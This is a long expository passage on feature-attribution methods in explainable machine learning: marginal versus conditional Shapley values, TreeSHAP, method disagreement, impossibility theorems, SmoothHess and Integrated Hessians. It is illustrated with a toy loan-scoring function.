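Most models can't accept an input with a missing value, so another value has to take its place. There are two common ways to choose the replacement.

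The marginal value function fills in absent features from the background data without regard to the features that are present. It is also called interventional. The conditional value function, also called observational, fills them in only from people who share the applicant's known values:

vmarginal(S) = average of f(xS, X′) over everyone

vconditional(S) = average of f(X) over people with XS = xS

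Here xS is the applicant's values for the features in S, and X′ is other people's values for the rest. If S contains only "heavy debts", the marginal function combines heavy debts with the payment histories of all borrowers, while the conditional function uses only the histories of borrowers with heavy debts. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree when the features are independent but generally give different Shapley values when the features are dependent.

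*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that uses only the first of two features, f(x1, x2) = x1. Suppose x1 is 1 if a borrower has a debt problem and 0 if not, and x2 does the same for missed payments. Half of all borrowers have both problems and half have neither. The average prediction is ½ and the prediction for a borrower with both problems is 1, so the explanation has to account for a gap of ½.

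| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| Debts | 1 | 1 |
| Missed payments | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal values differ in the third row. Once we know the borrower missed payments, we also know they have debts, so the conditional value rises to 1. The marginal value stays at ½ because the model doesn't use missed payments. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal Shapley values of ½ for the debts and 0 for the missed payments, and conditional Shapley values of ¼ for each.

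Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right one to use in the definition. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set its value directly without changing the others. Conditioning mixes this effect with the information one feature gives about another. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

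However, the marginal function can depend on the model's scores for combinations of features that never occur. Suppose the lender's own function, 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2, scores the same population, in which nobody has one problem without the other. The marginal values then depend on the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula returns 3 and 2 there, but a trained neural network might return almost anything, because no borrower in its training data had just one problem. The conditional values depend only on the scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where there are real borrowers. LIME has the same weakness as the marginal function, because, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, its default version for tables samples each feature separately, so the copies do not preserve correlations in the training data.

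### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each definition suits a different purpose. Marginal values are true to the model because a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero, while conditional values spread credit over features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

Their example for the model is a lender. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley value. Starting from the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values and measured the fall in the predicted log-odds of default, the scale on which logistic regression is linear. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional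 one.

That result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values mean more than it shows that they are better. It still supports using them for refused applicants, who want to know how this lender's model used their file. A conditional explanation could lead them to fix something that the model never uses.

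Chen and colleagues use an example from cancer research to show when an explanation should reflect the data. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking them by marginal values did. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment, who doesn't care which of several similar genes the model kept.

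The biologist could also change the model. In the simulation, Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and found that the model itself then spread the credit. Changing the model may be simpler than changing the explanation, particularly because conditional values require an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. For the linear models in their paper, they made this manageable by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

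Conditional values can help in an audit for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. Body mass index got a marginal value of zero because the model didn't use it, but a clear conditional value because it is correlated with features that the model did use. A lender's model that excludes ethnicity may similarly rely on it indirectly, through features that stand in for it. Conditional values would help reveal such a link, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can find it too. Conditional values would not prove that the model uses the excluded feature, and anyone who mistook them for marginal values could wrongly accuse the lender of using ethnicity as an input.

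For most explanations of individual decisions, the marginal definition is the better default.

### TreeSHAP

Many models for tables of data are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a way to calculate Shapley values for these ensembles without sampling sets of features.

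TreeSHAP computes v(S) by walking down a tree. At a split on a feature that is present, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Repeating the walk for every set S would take too long with many features, so TreeSHAP makes one walk and records, at each branch, what proportion of the sets of each size would get there. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights a set by its size. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can process each tree separately and add the results.

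Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the method with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease, in data where the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common. The first tree predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so the average prediction is 20. Learning that a patient has one of the symptoms raises the expected risk to 40, and learning that they also have the other raises it to 80. Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it is credited with the average, 30.

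The second tree adds 10 points for a cough. A patient with both symptoms now scores 90, the average score is 25, and the Shapley values are 30 for fever and 35 for cough. An older method for trees credits each feature with the change in the average at its own split, so it uses only one order of the features. The first tree splits on fever first, so the older method gives cough 40 points. The second splits on cough first, so cough gets only 25 points even though this tree depends on it more, a reversal that the consistency property is meant to rule out.

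TreeSHAP uses the training counts, so it needs no background data, but the counts also give it its own value function. If a tree splits only on debt, missed payments get zero credit even when they are perfectly correlated with debt, whereas true conditional values would give them half the credit. The counts generally don't reproduce the marginal values either, because they describe only the examples that reached a particular branch.

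SHAP now offers both this path-dependent version and an interventional one, which computes marginal values using a background dataset. Since version 0.47, it has by default used the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. It recommends 100 to 1,000 rows of background data. Leaving out this optional argument can therefore change the kind of explanation an analyst gets. The shapiq library uses the path-dependent version unless the user asks for the other.

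SHAP values can also be misread because of their units. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree library, the default SHAP values add up to the log-odds, not a probability. A value of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, which raises a probability of 50% to about 62%, but a probability of 1% to only about 1.6%.

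## Why do the methods disagree?

For the refused applicant, the gradient is (7, 6), Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give (5, 4), and LIME's result ranges from (5, 4) to (7, 6), depending on its kernel width. All four methods rank the debts above the missed payments here, but on real data they often rank features differently.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They paid little attention to the importance scores themselves, which 24 thought were not comparable across methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal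 in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that match on both. If one method's top three features are debt, income and age, and another's are income, debt and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features, using the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

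They then compared plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They drew enough samples for the explanations to settle, so chance explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

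On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. But the first two methods did not agree with the other two.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of them, the most common reasons for preferring one were that its method had better theory or a newer paper (33%) and that it matched intuition (32%). Relying on intuition is risky, because the explanation that looks odd may be the one that reveals a fault in the model. Of the 14 participants who had seen such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

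### When SmoothGrad and LIME are the same

The split between gradient methods and perturbation-based methods explains less of this than one might expect. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME have the same expected output. Their version, C-LIME, is for continuous features. It draws copies from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input, weights them equally and fits an ordinary linear regression, without on/off components, quartiles or a penalty on complexity. If SmoothGrad draws its noisy copies from the same distribution, with covariance matrix Σ, both methods give on average

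Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random copy and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the model's output.

The proof is short for a single feature with noise of variance σ². The slope of a linear regression is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, so C-LIME gives cov(a, f(a))/σ². SmoothGrad gives the average slope, ∫ f′(a) p(a) da, where p is the Gaussian density. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ f(a) p′(a) da. For a Gaussian centred on x, p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a)/σ², so the average slope is

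(1/σ²) ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = cov(a, f(a))/σ²

This step is known as Stein's lemma, and it also works for many features.

C-LIME is therefore more like SmoothGrad than like the LIME most people use. For the lender's function, it gives 7 and 6, as SmoothGrad does, whereas on/off LIME with equal weights gives 5 and 4.

The proof requires both methods to use the same Gaussian and the model to have no jumps. A decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would return zeros, while C-LIME would pick up the jumps between its copies of the input. The methods also agree only on average, so their results can still differ in small samples. C-LIME may need more samples than SmoothGrad. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues prove, the number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME.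 In their experiments, both methods settled with far fewer copies than the bounds require, and SmoothGrad settled faster.

### Eight linear approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the idea to eight methods. It shows that each one finds the linear function that best matches the model over some set of points. The methods differ in which points they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes. When a method matches slopes, the best fit is the average slope over the points.

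| Method | Points | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian cloud around the input | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian cloud around the input | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same cloud, shrunk to the input | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line, at the input | Slopes |
| LIME | On/off copies, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
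| KernelSHAP | On/off copies, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies that switch one feature at a time | Outputs |

The framework explains the pattern Krishna and colleagues found. The top three methods in the table return slopes, while the other five return something closer to a slope multiplied by the feature's value. This multiplication can change the ranking even when the model is linear. For example, a lender might score applicants with 3x1 + 2x2, where x1 is debt and x2 is missed payments. For an applicant at (0.5, 1), debt ranks first by slope (3 versus 2), but missed payments rank first by slope times value (2 versus 1.5). Han and colleagues saw the same grouping when they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. SmoothGrad and plain gradients gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients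 and gradient times input formed another cluster.

One proposed test for choosing among the methods is whether the explanation of a linear model recovers the model's weights. With continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods fail because they return the weights multiplied by the input. But an applicant who asks how many points their debts added to the score wants those products. The test favours methods that describe how the model behaves near the input, which is only one of the things people want from an explanation.

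LIME and KernelSHAP can also disagree because LIME's linear function has a free intercept. When Patel replaced exact ages with age bands, KernelSHAP's attribution to age tended to change more when the prediction changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10. This makes sense if LIME's intercept absorbs a general rise or fall in the prediction, whereas the sum of the SHAP values must reflect it. But LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as KernelSHAP's, and Patel warns that this noise may have hidden a real effect.

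### No free lunch

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Take the best linear approximation to a model over all possible inputs, and let d be its largest error. Then any linear explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has an error of at least d somewhere in another. This is because every linear explanation must have an error of at least d at some input, or it would be better than the best approximation, and any neighbourhood containing that input therefore includes an error of at least d.

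The lender's function shows where the errors go. The corner check, which adds the scores at (1, 1) and (0, 0) and subtracts those at (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives 4 for the model but 0 for any linear function. The errors at the four corners must therefore make up the missing 4 points:

| Linear function | Error at (0, 0) | Error at (1, 0) | Error at (0, 1) | Error at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: −4 + 7x1 + 6x2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
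| KernelSHAP: 5x1 + 4x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights: −1 + 5x1 + 4x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here d is 1, and equally weighted LIME achieves it. The gradient and KernelSHAP have larger errors at some corners but none at the others, so someone who knows which change matters can choose the method that is accurate for that change.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain no inputs that anyone cares about. But it does show that it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. It also affects how to test explanations. Han and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on whether a test switched features off or added noise to them.

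### Two ways to share an interaction

Even complete methods with the same baseline can disagree. Suppose the lender squares the debts in the joint term, making it 4x1²x2. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), there are still 4 points to share.

Integrated Gradients averages each input's slope along the line of points (α, α) from α = 0 to α = 1. The slopes are 8x1x2 for debt and 4x1² for missed payments, which equal 8α² and 4α² on this line. The average of α² is 1/3, so debt gets 8/3 and missed payments get 4/3.

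The term is 0 with either feature alone and 4 with both, so whichever feature is added last contributes all 4 points. Each feature is last in half of the orders, so the term adds 2 points to each feature's Shapley value.

Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature adds when both grow from the baseline together at a steady rate. Doubling debt quadruples the term, while doubling missed payments only doubles it, so debt gets twice the credit. The Shapley value measures how much each feature adds, on average, when it moves from its baseline value to its actual value in one step. This calculation uses only debts of 0 and 1, so the exponent makes no difference. The two methods agree on the original function because it is linear in each feature separately.

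The Shapley question suits features that are either present or absent, such as a past bankruptcy. The path is more meaningful for debts, which people build up gradually, though a person's debts and missed payments need not grow in proportion. If the applicant halved their debts, the term would fall by 3 points, from 4 to 1, but neither answer shows this.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement among methods that remove features to what replaces a removed feature and how much of each interaction the method counts. In the lender's original function, the debts contribute 3 points if they are added first, which counts none of the interaction, and 7 if they are added last, which counts all of it. The Shapley value of 5 counts half. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two such methods use the same replacement values, the gap between their attributions for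 a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve that feature.

Their remedy is to split the data into regions with little interaction and explain each region separately. Among applicants with missed payments (x2 = 1), the lender's score is 2 + 7x1. Every method gives the applicant's debt an attribution of 7 when the comparison is with someone in this group who has no debts. The methods agree because the comparison is narrower. It leaves out everyone with a clean payment record, so the missed payments get an attribution of zero.

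In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) change the model instead, penalising a neural network during training when its gradients and Integrated Gradients disagree. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not cover, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy but still beat logistic regression. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty may push the network towards a linear function, which would fit Han and colleagues' account. They concede that more agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

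### The impossibility theorem

Methods can agree exactly and still not answer the applicant's question. Suppose a second lender's score equals the first lender's plus a term that depends only on debt. This term rises steadily from 0 at x1 = 0 to 1.4 at x1 = 0.9, then falls steeply, passing through 0 at x1 = 1. Because the term is zero for both the applicant and the clean record, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give 5 and 4 for both lenders. But if the applicant pays off a tenth of the debts, the first lender's score falls from 9 to 8.3, while the second lender's rises to 9.7.

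*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, in some cases do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each.

Anyone who sees only the attributions in this example must treat the two lenders alike. If they answer "yes, paying off a little debt will lower the score" 70% of the time, they will be right 70% of the time about the first lender and 30% of the time about the second. The two rates always add up to 100%, as they would for someone who ignored the attributions and guessed by tossing a coin.

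The argument holds only if the class of models is flexible enough to include both lenders. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models do not, because dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the model's slope for that feature everywhere. The question must also concern a region that excludes the baseline. If the applicant asks what would happen if both features returned to the baseline, completeness implies that the score would fall by exactly 9.

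Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on both lenders here and are equally unhelpful about both, although Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that methods must disagree. The theorem is also separate from Caraker and colleagues' result, which concerns rankings that change when a model with correlated features is retrained.

The second lender's model is a worst case that probably nobody would build, but ordinary saturation causes the same trouble. Take the score that rises with missed payments until x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, missed payments get an attribution of 1, just as they would if the score were x/2. Yet a small reduction in missed payments would lower the score only in the x/2 model. The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases mislead people in practice, which is an empirical question.

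Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. One extra query, with debt set to 0.9, answers the applicant's question. Few methods do better when the question is clear and the model is available. Direct querying is less helpful to someone who has hundreds of features and doesn't yet know what to ask, which is often why people use attributions.

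Others have changed the form of the explanation. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method that is deliberately neither complete nor linear. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that the method succeeds where the others fail. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result, that attributions to single features fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups of features instead. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends explanation methods more generally. It accepts many criticisms as guidance for research but rejects the idea that people should stop using the methods until they are perfect. This argument is persuasive for a data scientist who can check an explanation against the model, but less so for an applicant who receives only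 a letter.

### Purely local methods

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. The slope for debt is 7 for the first lender and 7 − 14 = −7 for the second, so the gradient correctly distinguishes the lenders for small changes, but it can mislead about large ones. If the applicant halves the debts, the second lender's score falls to about 6.3, although the negative slope suggests that it would rise.

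Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove limits for local methods too. They consider a user who knows what class of functions the model belongs to and has seen one prediction, and call an explanation informative if it lets that user rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because a tiny bump in the function at that point can produce any gradient without affecting the sampled predictions. This remains true if the function's steepness is limited, but if the rate at which its slope can change is limited as well, the gradient becomes informative because it constrains the predictions nearby.

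Likewise, SHAP values for decision trees are informative if the trees' depth is limited, but not if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. They are uninformative even for sums of deep trees that each use a single feature, where SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly. An explanation can therefore describe one prediction correctly and still give no guarantee about any other.

These are strict standards. The negative results cover every function in the class, even those that training is unlikely to produce, and the positive ones require only that an explanation rule something out. But the results suggest a practical improvement, which is to report how fast the slope can change along with the slope itself. If a lender states that the slope for debt is 7 and that the slope's rate of change never exceeds 4 in size, then paying off a tenth of the debts must lower the score by at least 0.7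 − ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.68 points. The second lender could not truthfully say this, because its slope jumps at x1 = 0.9.

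## How do second derivatives reveal interactions?

A gradient predicts what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The second-order Taylor expansion adds a correction for features that change together:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σi δi × ∂f/∂xi + ½ Σi Σj δiδj × ∂²f/∂xi∂xj

Here δi is the change in feature i. The double sum includes each pair of different features twice, which cancels the ½, so features i and j together contribute δiδj times their mixed derivative.

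Suppose the refused applicant, whose score is 9, halves both the debts and the missed payments. With slopes of 7 and 6, the score falls by 3.5 and 3 points, to 2.5. The mixed derivative of 4 adds (−½) × (−½) × 4 = 1 point, giving 3.5. This is exactly the lender's score at (½, ½), because the function has no terms above second order.

The gradient alone overstates the drop in the score because it holds both slopes at their present values. The slope for debt, 3 + 4x2, falls from 7 to 5 as the missed payments fall from 1 to ½, so each unit of debt the applicant pays off lowers the score by fewer points. The mixed derivative corrects for this change. The diagonal entries of the input Hessian measure curvature in a single feature, not interaction between features.

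A positive mixed derivative means that the slope for one feature rises as the other feature increases. If that slope is negative, a small rise brings it closer to zero and weakens the feature's effect, so a positive mixed derivative doesn't always mean that two features strengthen each other. The size of a mixed derivative, like that of a slope, depends on units, so comparing pairs fairly requires multiplying each mixed derivative by the changes in its two features.

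### ReLU networks have a zero Hessian

Suppose another lender uses a tiny network with one ReLU unit:

r(x1, x2) = 3x1 + 2x2 + 4 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

This model gives the same scores as the first lender's at all four corners (0, 3, 2 and 9) and the same gradient, (7, 6), for the applicant. The corner check again gives an interaction of 4. But the second derivatives of every ReLU network are zero except at the folds in its graph, where they don't exist. Here the fold is along the line x1 + x2 = 1.

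Averaging Hessians over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, doesn't help. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Hessian is zero at every copy, because a copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a fold between linear regions.

The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU after training with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

SoftPlusβ(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

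A larger β makes a sharper bend, and as β grows the curve approaches ReLU. Janizek and colleagues make this replacement without changing the trained weights. Their paper mistakenly prints the exponent as −βx, which would make the curve approach the mirror image of ReLU. Some networks don't need the replacement. DistilBERT, a language model that Janizek and colleagues explain, uses the GELU unit, which is already smooth.

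The choice of β can determine whether the Hessian shows an interaction. For the one-unit network, the mixed derivative at the applicant's position is 0.002 with β = 10. It peaks at about 0.9 when β is about 1.5, and no choice of β brings it near 4. This isn't quite an error, because the applicant is some way from the fold, and the two features are additive there for small changes. A Hessian at one point describes those small changes, whereas the corner check describes the whole change back to a clean record.

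### SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues smooth the output of the network instead of its units. They average f over Gaussian noise around each point and take the Hessian of the resulting function, whose gradient is what SmoothGrad gives. The averaging has to come first, because differentiating f twice and then averaging gives zero. Averaging rounds off the folds in f, so the smoothed function can have nonzero second derivatives.

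Computing the smoothed function exactly is impractical, but Stein's lemma, which links C-LIME to SmoothGrad, provides a way round. Applied to slopes instead of outputs, it gives

SmoothHessij(x) = (1/σ²) × average of εi × ∂f/∂xj (x + ε)

where ε is the noise and σ² its variance in each feature. The formula asks whether the slope for missed payments tends to be higher in copies that happen to have more debt. In the one-unit network it does, because more debt makes it likelier that a copy is past the fold, where the slope is 6 instead of 2. The computer needs only ordinary gradients. Since the estimates for (i, j) and (j, i) differ by chance, Torop and colleagues average the two. The standard second-order version of the lemma requires a function without folds, and their main theoretical contribution is a proof that this average still gives the Hessian of the smoothed function for a ReLU network.

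For the first lender's function, SmoothHess gives 4 at any noise level. For the one-unit network, it gives 0.83 with σ = 0.5 but only 0.01 with σ = 0.2, because few noisy copies reach the fold at the smaller σ. The user still has to choose a distance, but σ, unlike β, is measured in the units of the features.

To compare the two kinds of smoothing, Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network to memorise the function Kx1x2, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. They then measured the interaction at the origin, where the quadrants meet. Weighting all directions equally should give the average, 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every noise level except the smallest, while the SoftPlus Hessian came close only within a narrow range of β. SoftPlus smooths each unit in the network separately, so it can weight some directions more than others. The average describes individual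 quadrants poorly, though. It is mildly positive, while the interaction in the fourth quadrant is −10.

A second test measured how well the derivatives at an image predict the network's output at random points within a given distance. These are the mean squared errors for the score of the predicted class on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs:

| Derivatives used | Within 0.25 | Within 1 |
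|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 0.013 | 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.12 |

Most of the improvement comes from smoothing the gradient, but second derivatives reduce the error further. SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance, even though Torop and colleagues tried only three noise levels for it and more than 100 values of β for SoftPlus. Its lead over SoftPlus was often small. On handwritten digits, its error within a distance of 1 was 0.000067, compared with 0.000081 for SoftPlus. The test measures the error of the whole approximation, so it doesn't show that the value for any particular pair of pixels is right.

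Second derivatives can also mislead far from the original input. Torop and colleagues used each approximation to find the small change to an image most likely to alter the network's prediction. The changes found with SmoothHess were usually the most effective. But among the largest changes to CIFAR-10 images, those found with SmoothGrad alone altered every prediction, while those found with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together left 4.5% unaltered.

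The SmoothHess paper also applies the method to a medical model that predicts how much air a patient can breathe out in one second, using recordings that are normally unusable because the patient coughed. In a recording with an early cough, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the pause that the cough caused. In a recording without an early cough, the interactions were weaker and came later. This makes medical sense, but two recordings are too few to test the method.

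Another approach to the ReLU problem has much weaker support. In *Second Glance*, Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan train a second network to predict the gradients of the first, then differentiate the second network. As validation, they report that the signs of the resulting interactions matched those from SHAP 45.4% and 50.4% of the time on two datasets. But random signs would also match about half the time. SHAP was also explaining a different model, so even a good method might have disagreed with it.

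### Integrated Hessians

A smooth network can still have a zero Hessian where its output has levelled off. A clear example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. Janizek and colleagues show that this output is almost flat around all four on/off combinations of the features, so the second derivatives there are close to zero even though the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other.

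Integrated Hessians gets past saturation by applying Integrated Gradients to itself. This works because an attribution is also a function of the input. For the first lender and a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions at any point are

φ1 = 3x1 + 2x1x2 for debt and φ2 = 2x2 + 2x1x2 for missed payments.

At (1, 1) these are the familiar 5 and 4. The next step is to explain the 5. The slopes of φ1 are 3 + 2x2 for debt and 2x1 for missed payments, and along the line from the baseline they average 4 and 1. So 4 of debt's 5 points come from debt itself and 1 comes from the missed payments. Treating φ2 in the same way gives the second row:

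| Attribution being explained | Due to debt | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt: 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed payments: 4 | 1 | 3 |

For two different features, the general formula is

Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

where s and t are positions along the two lines, one for each use of Integrated Gradients. One factor appears because a point at a fraction s of the way along a line moves only s times as far as the input does. The other appears because, at a fraction t of the way to the input, feature i is only that fraction of its full distance from the baseline. Each factor averages ½, so the constant mixed derivative of 4 contributes 4 × ¼ = 1, as in the table.

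The diagonal formula has a first-order part as well:

Γii = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi ds dt + (xi − x′i)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xi² ds dt

with both derivatives taken at the same point, x′ + st(x − x′). For debt, the average slope is 3 + 4 × ¼ = 4 and the second part is zero. For missed payments, the average slope is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3.

All the entries add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, which is 9 here. Janizek and colleagues call this property interaction completeness. Each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients attribution.

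For the XOR network at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives both features an attribution of zero, but Integrated Hessians gives diagonal entries of 5.48 and off-diagonal entries of −5.48. At (0, 0), all four Integrated Hessians entries are zero, so Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two inputs, which Integrated Gradients could not do.

### Half the interaction is in the main effects

In the lender's function, each diagonal entry includes part of the interaction as well as the feature's main effect. Debt alone adds 3 points and missed payments alone add 2, but their diagonal entries are 4 and 3. Those entries include 2 points of the 4-point interaction, and the two off-diagonal entries contain the other 2. So it is not quite right to interpret a diagonal entry, as Janizek and colleagues do, as the feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions with other features. An applicant who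 read the table that way would conclude that heavy debt alone adds 4 points.

Doubling the off-diagonal entries would fix this example but not others. With a baseline of zero, the off-diagonal entries receive 2ab/(a + b)² of the value of a term such as c × x1^a × x2^b. This share is half when the powers are equal and less when they differ. For 4x1²x2 at (1, 1), it is 4/9, or about 1.8 of the 4 points. For the one-unit ReLU network, each off-diagonal entry approaches 0.69 as SoftPlus gets sharper, although the network matches the first lender at every corner.

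The table has no entry for three-way interactions, so it also divides products of three features into main effects and pairwise interactions. At (1, 1, 1), the term 9x1x2x3 gives each feature a main effect of 1 and each pair an interaction of 2, even though the term is zero unless all three features are present. Janizek and colleagues note that applying Integrated Gradients a third time could in principle provide three-way interactions, but they don't pursue it.

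An off-diagonal entry can also be zero because the mixed derivative changes sign along the line and its values cancel. Integrated Hessians is therefore more useful for finding which pairs interact, and in which direction, than for measuring how many points an interaction contributed. The corner check measures that contribution directly when only two features matter.

### Tests with known interactions

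Nobody knows the true interactions inside a large network, so Janizek and colleagues tested the method on data they had made themselves. Each example had 10 random features, and its label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions between pairs, such as products or maximums. A network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly, and each explanation method then ranked the interactions. Following each ranking, the researchers destroyed the interactions in the labels one by one by multiplying them by random noise, and retrained the network five times after each step. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

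Tests of ordinary attributions remove features, but this doesn't work for testing interactions because it also removes the features' separate effects. In x1 + x2 + 0.1x3x4, for example, the only interaction is between x3 and x4, but removing x1 and x2 changes the output far more.

With all five types of interaction, Integrated Hessians beat the plain Hessian and three methods that don't use Shapley values, and tied with two indices that extend Shapley values to pairs of features. The main text of the 2020 preprint says it beat every existing method, but a figure caption and the appendix exclude the one Shapley index tested there, and the published version reports the tie. When the interactions were products, averaging over many baselines worked better than using any single one, and baselines from the training data worked best.

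A second test in the preprint compares each method's ranking of the pairs with the true ranking for each example. When the label was a sum of products, such as 10x1x2 − 9x1x3, the rank correlation was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.008 for the plain Hessian. Most of the gap is probably due to a difference in units. The mixed derivative of 10x1x2 is 10 for every example, whereas the term's contribution also depends on the values of x1 and x2. Multiplying each Hessian entry by the values of its two features should remove most of the gap.

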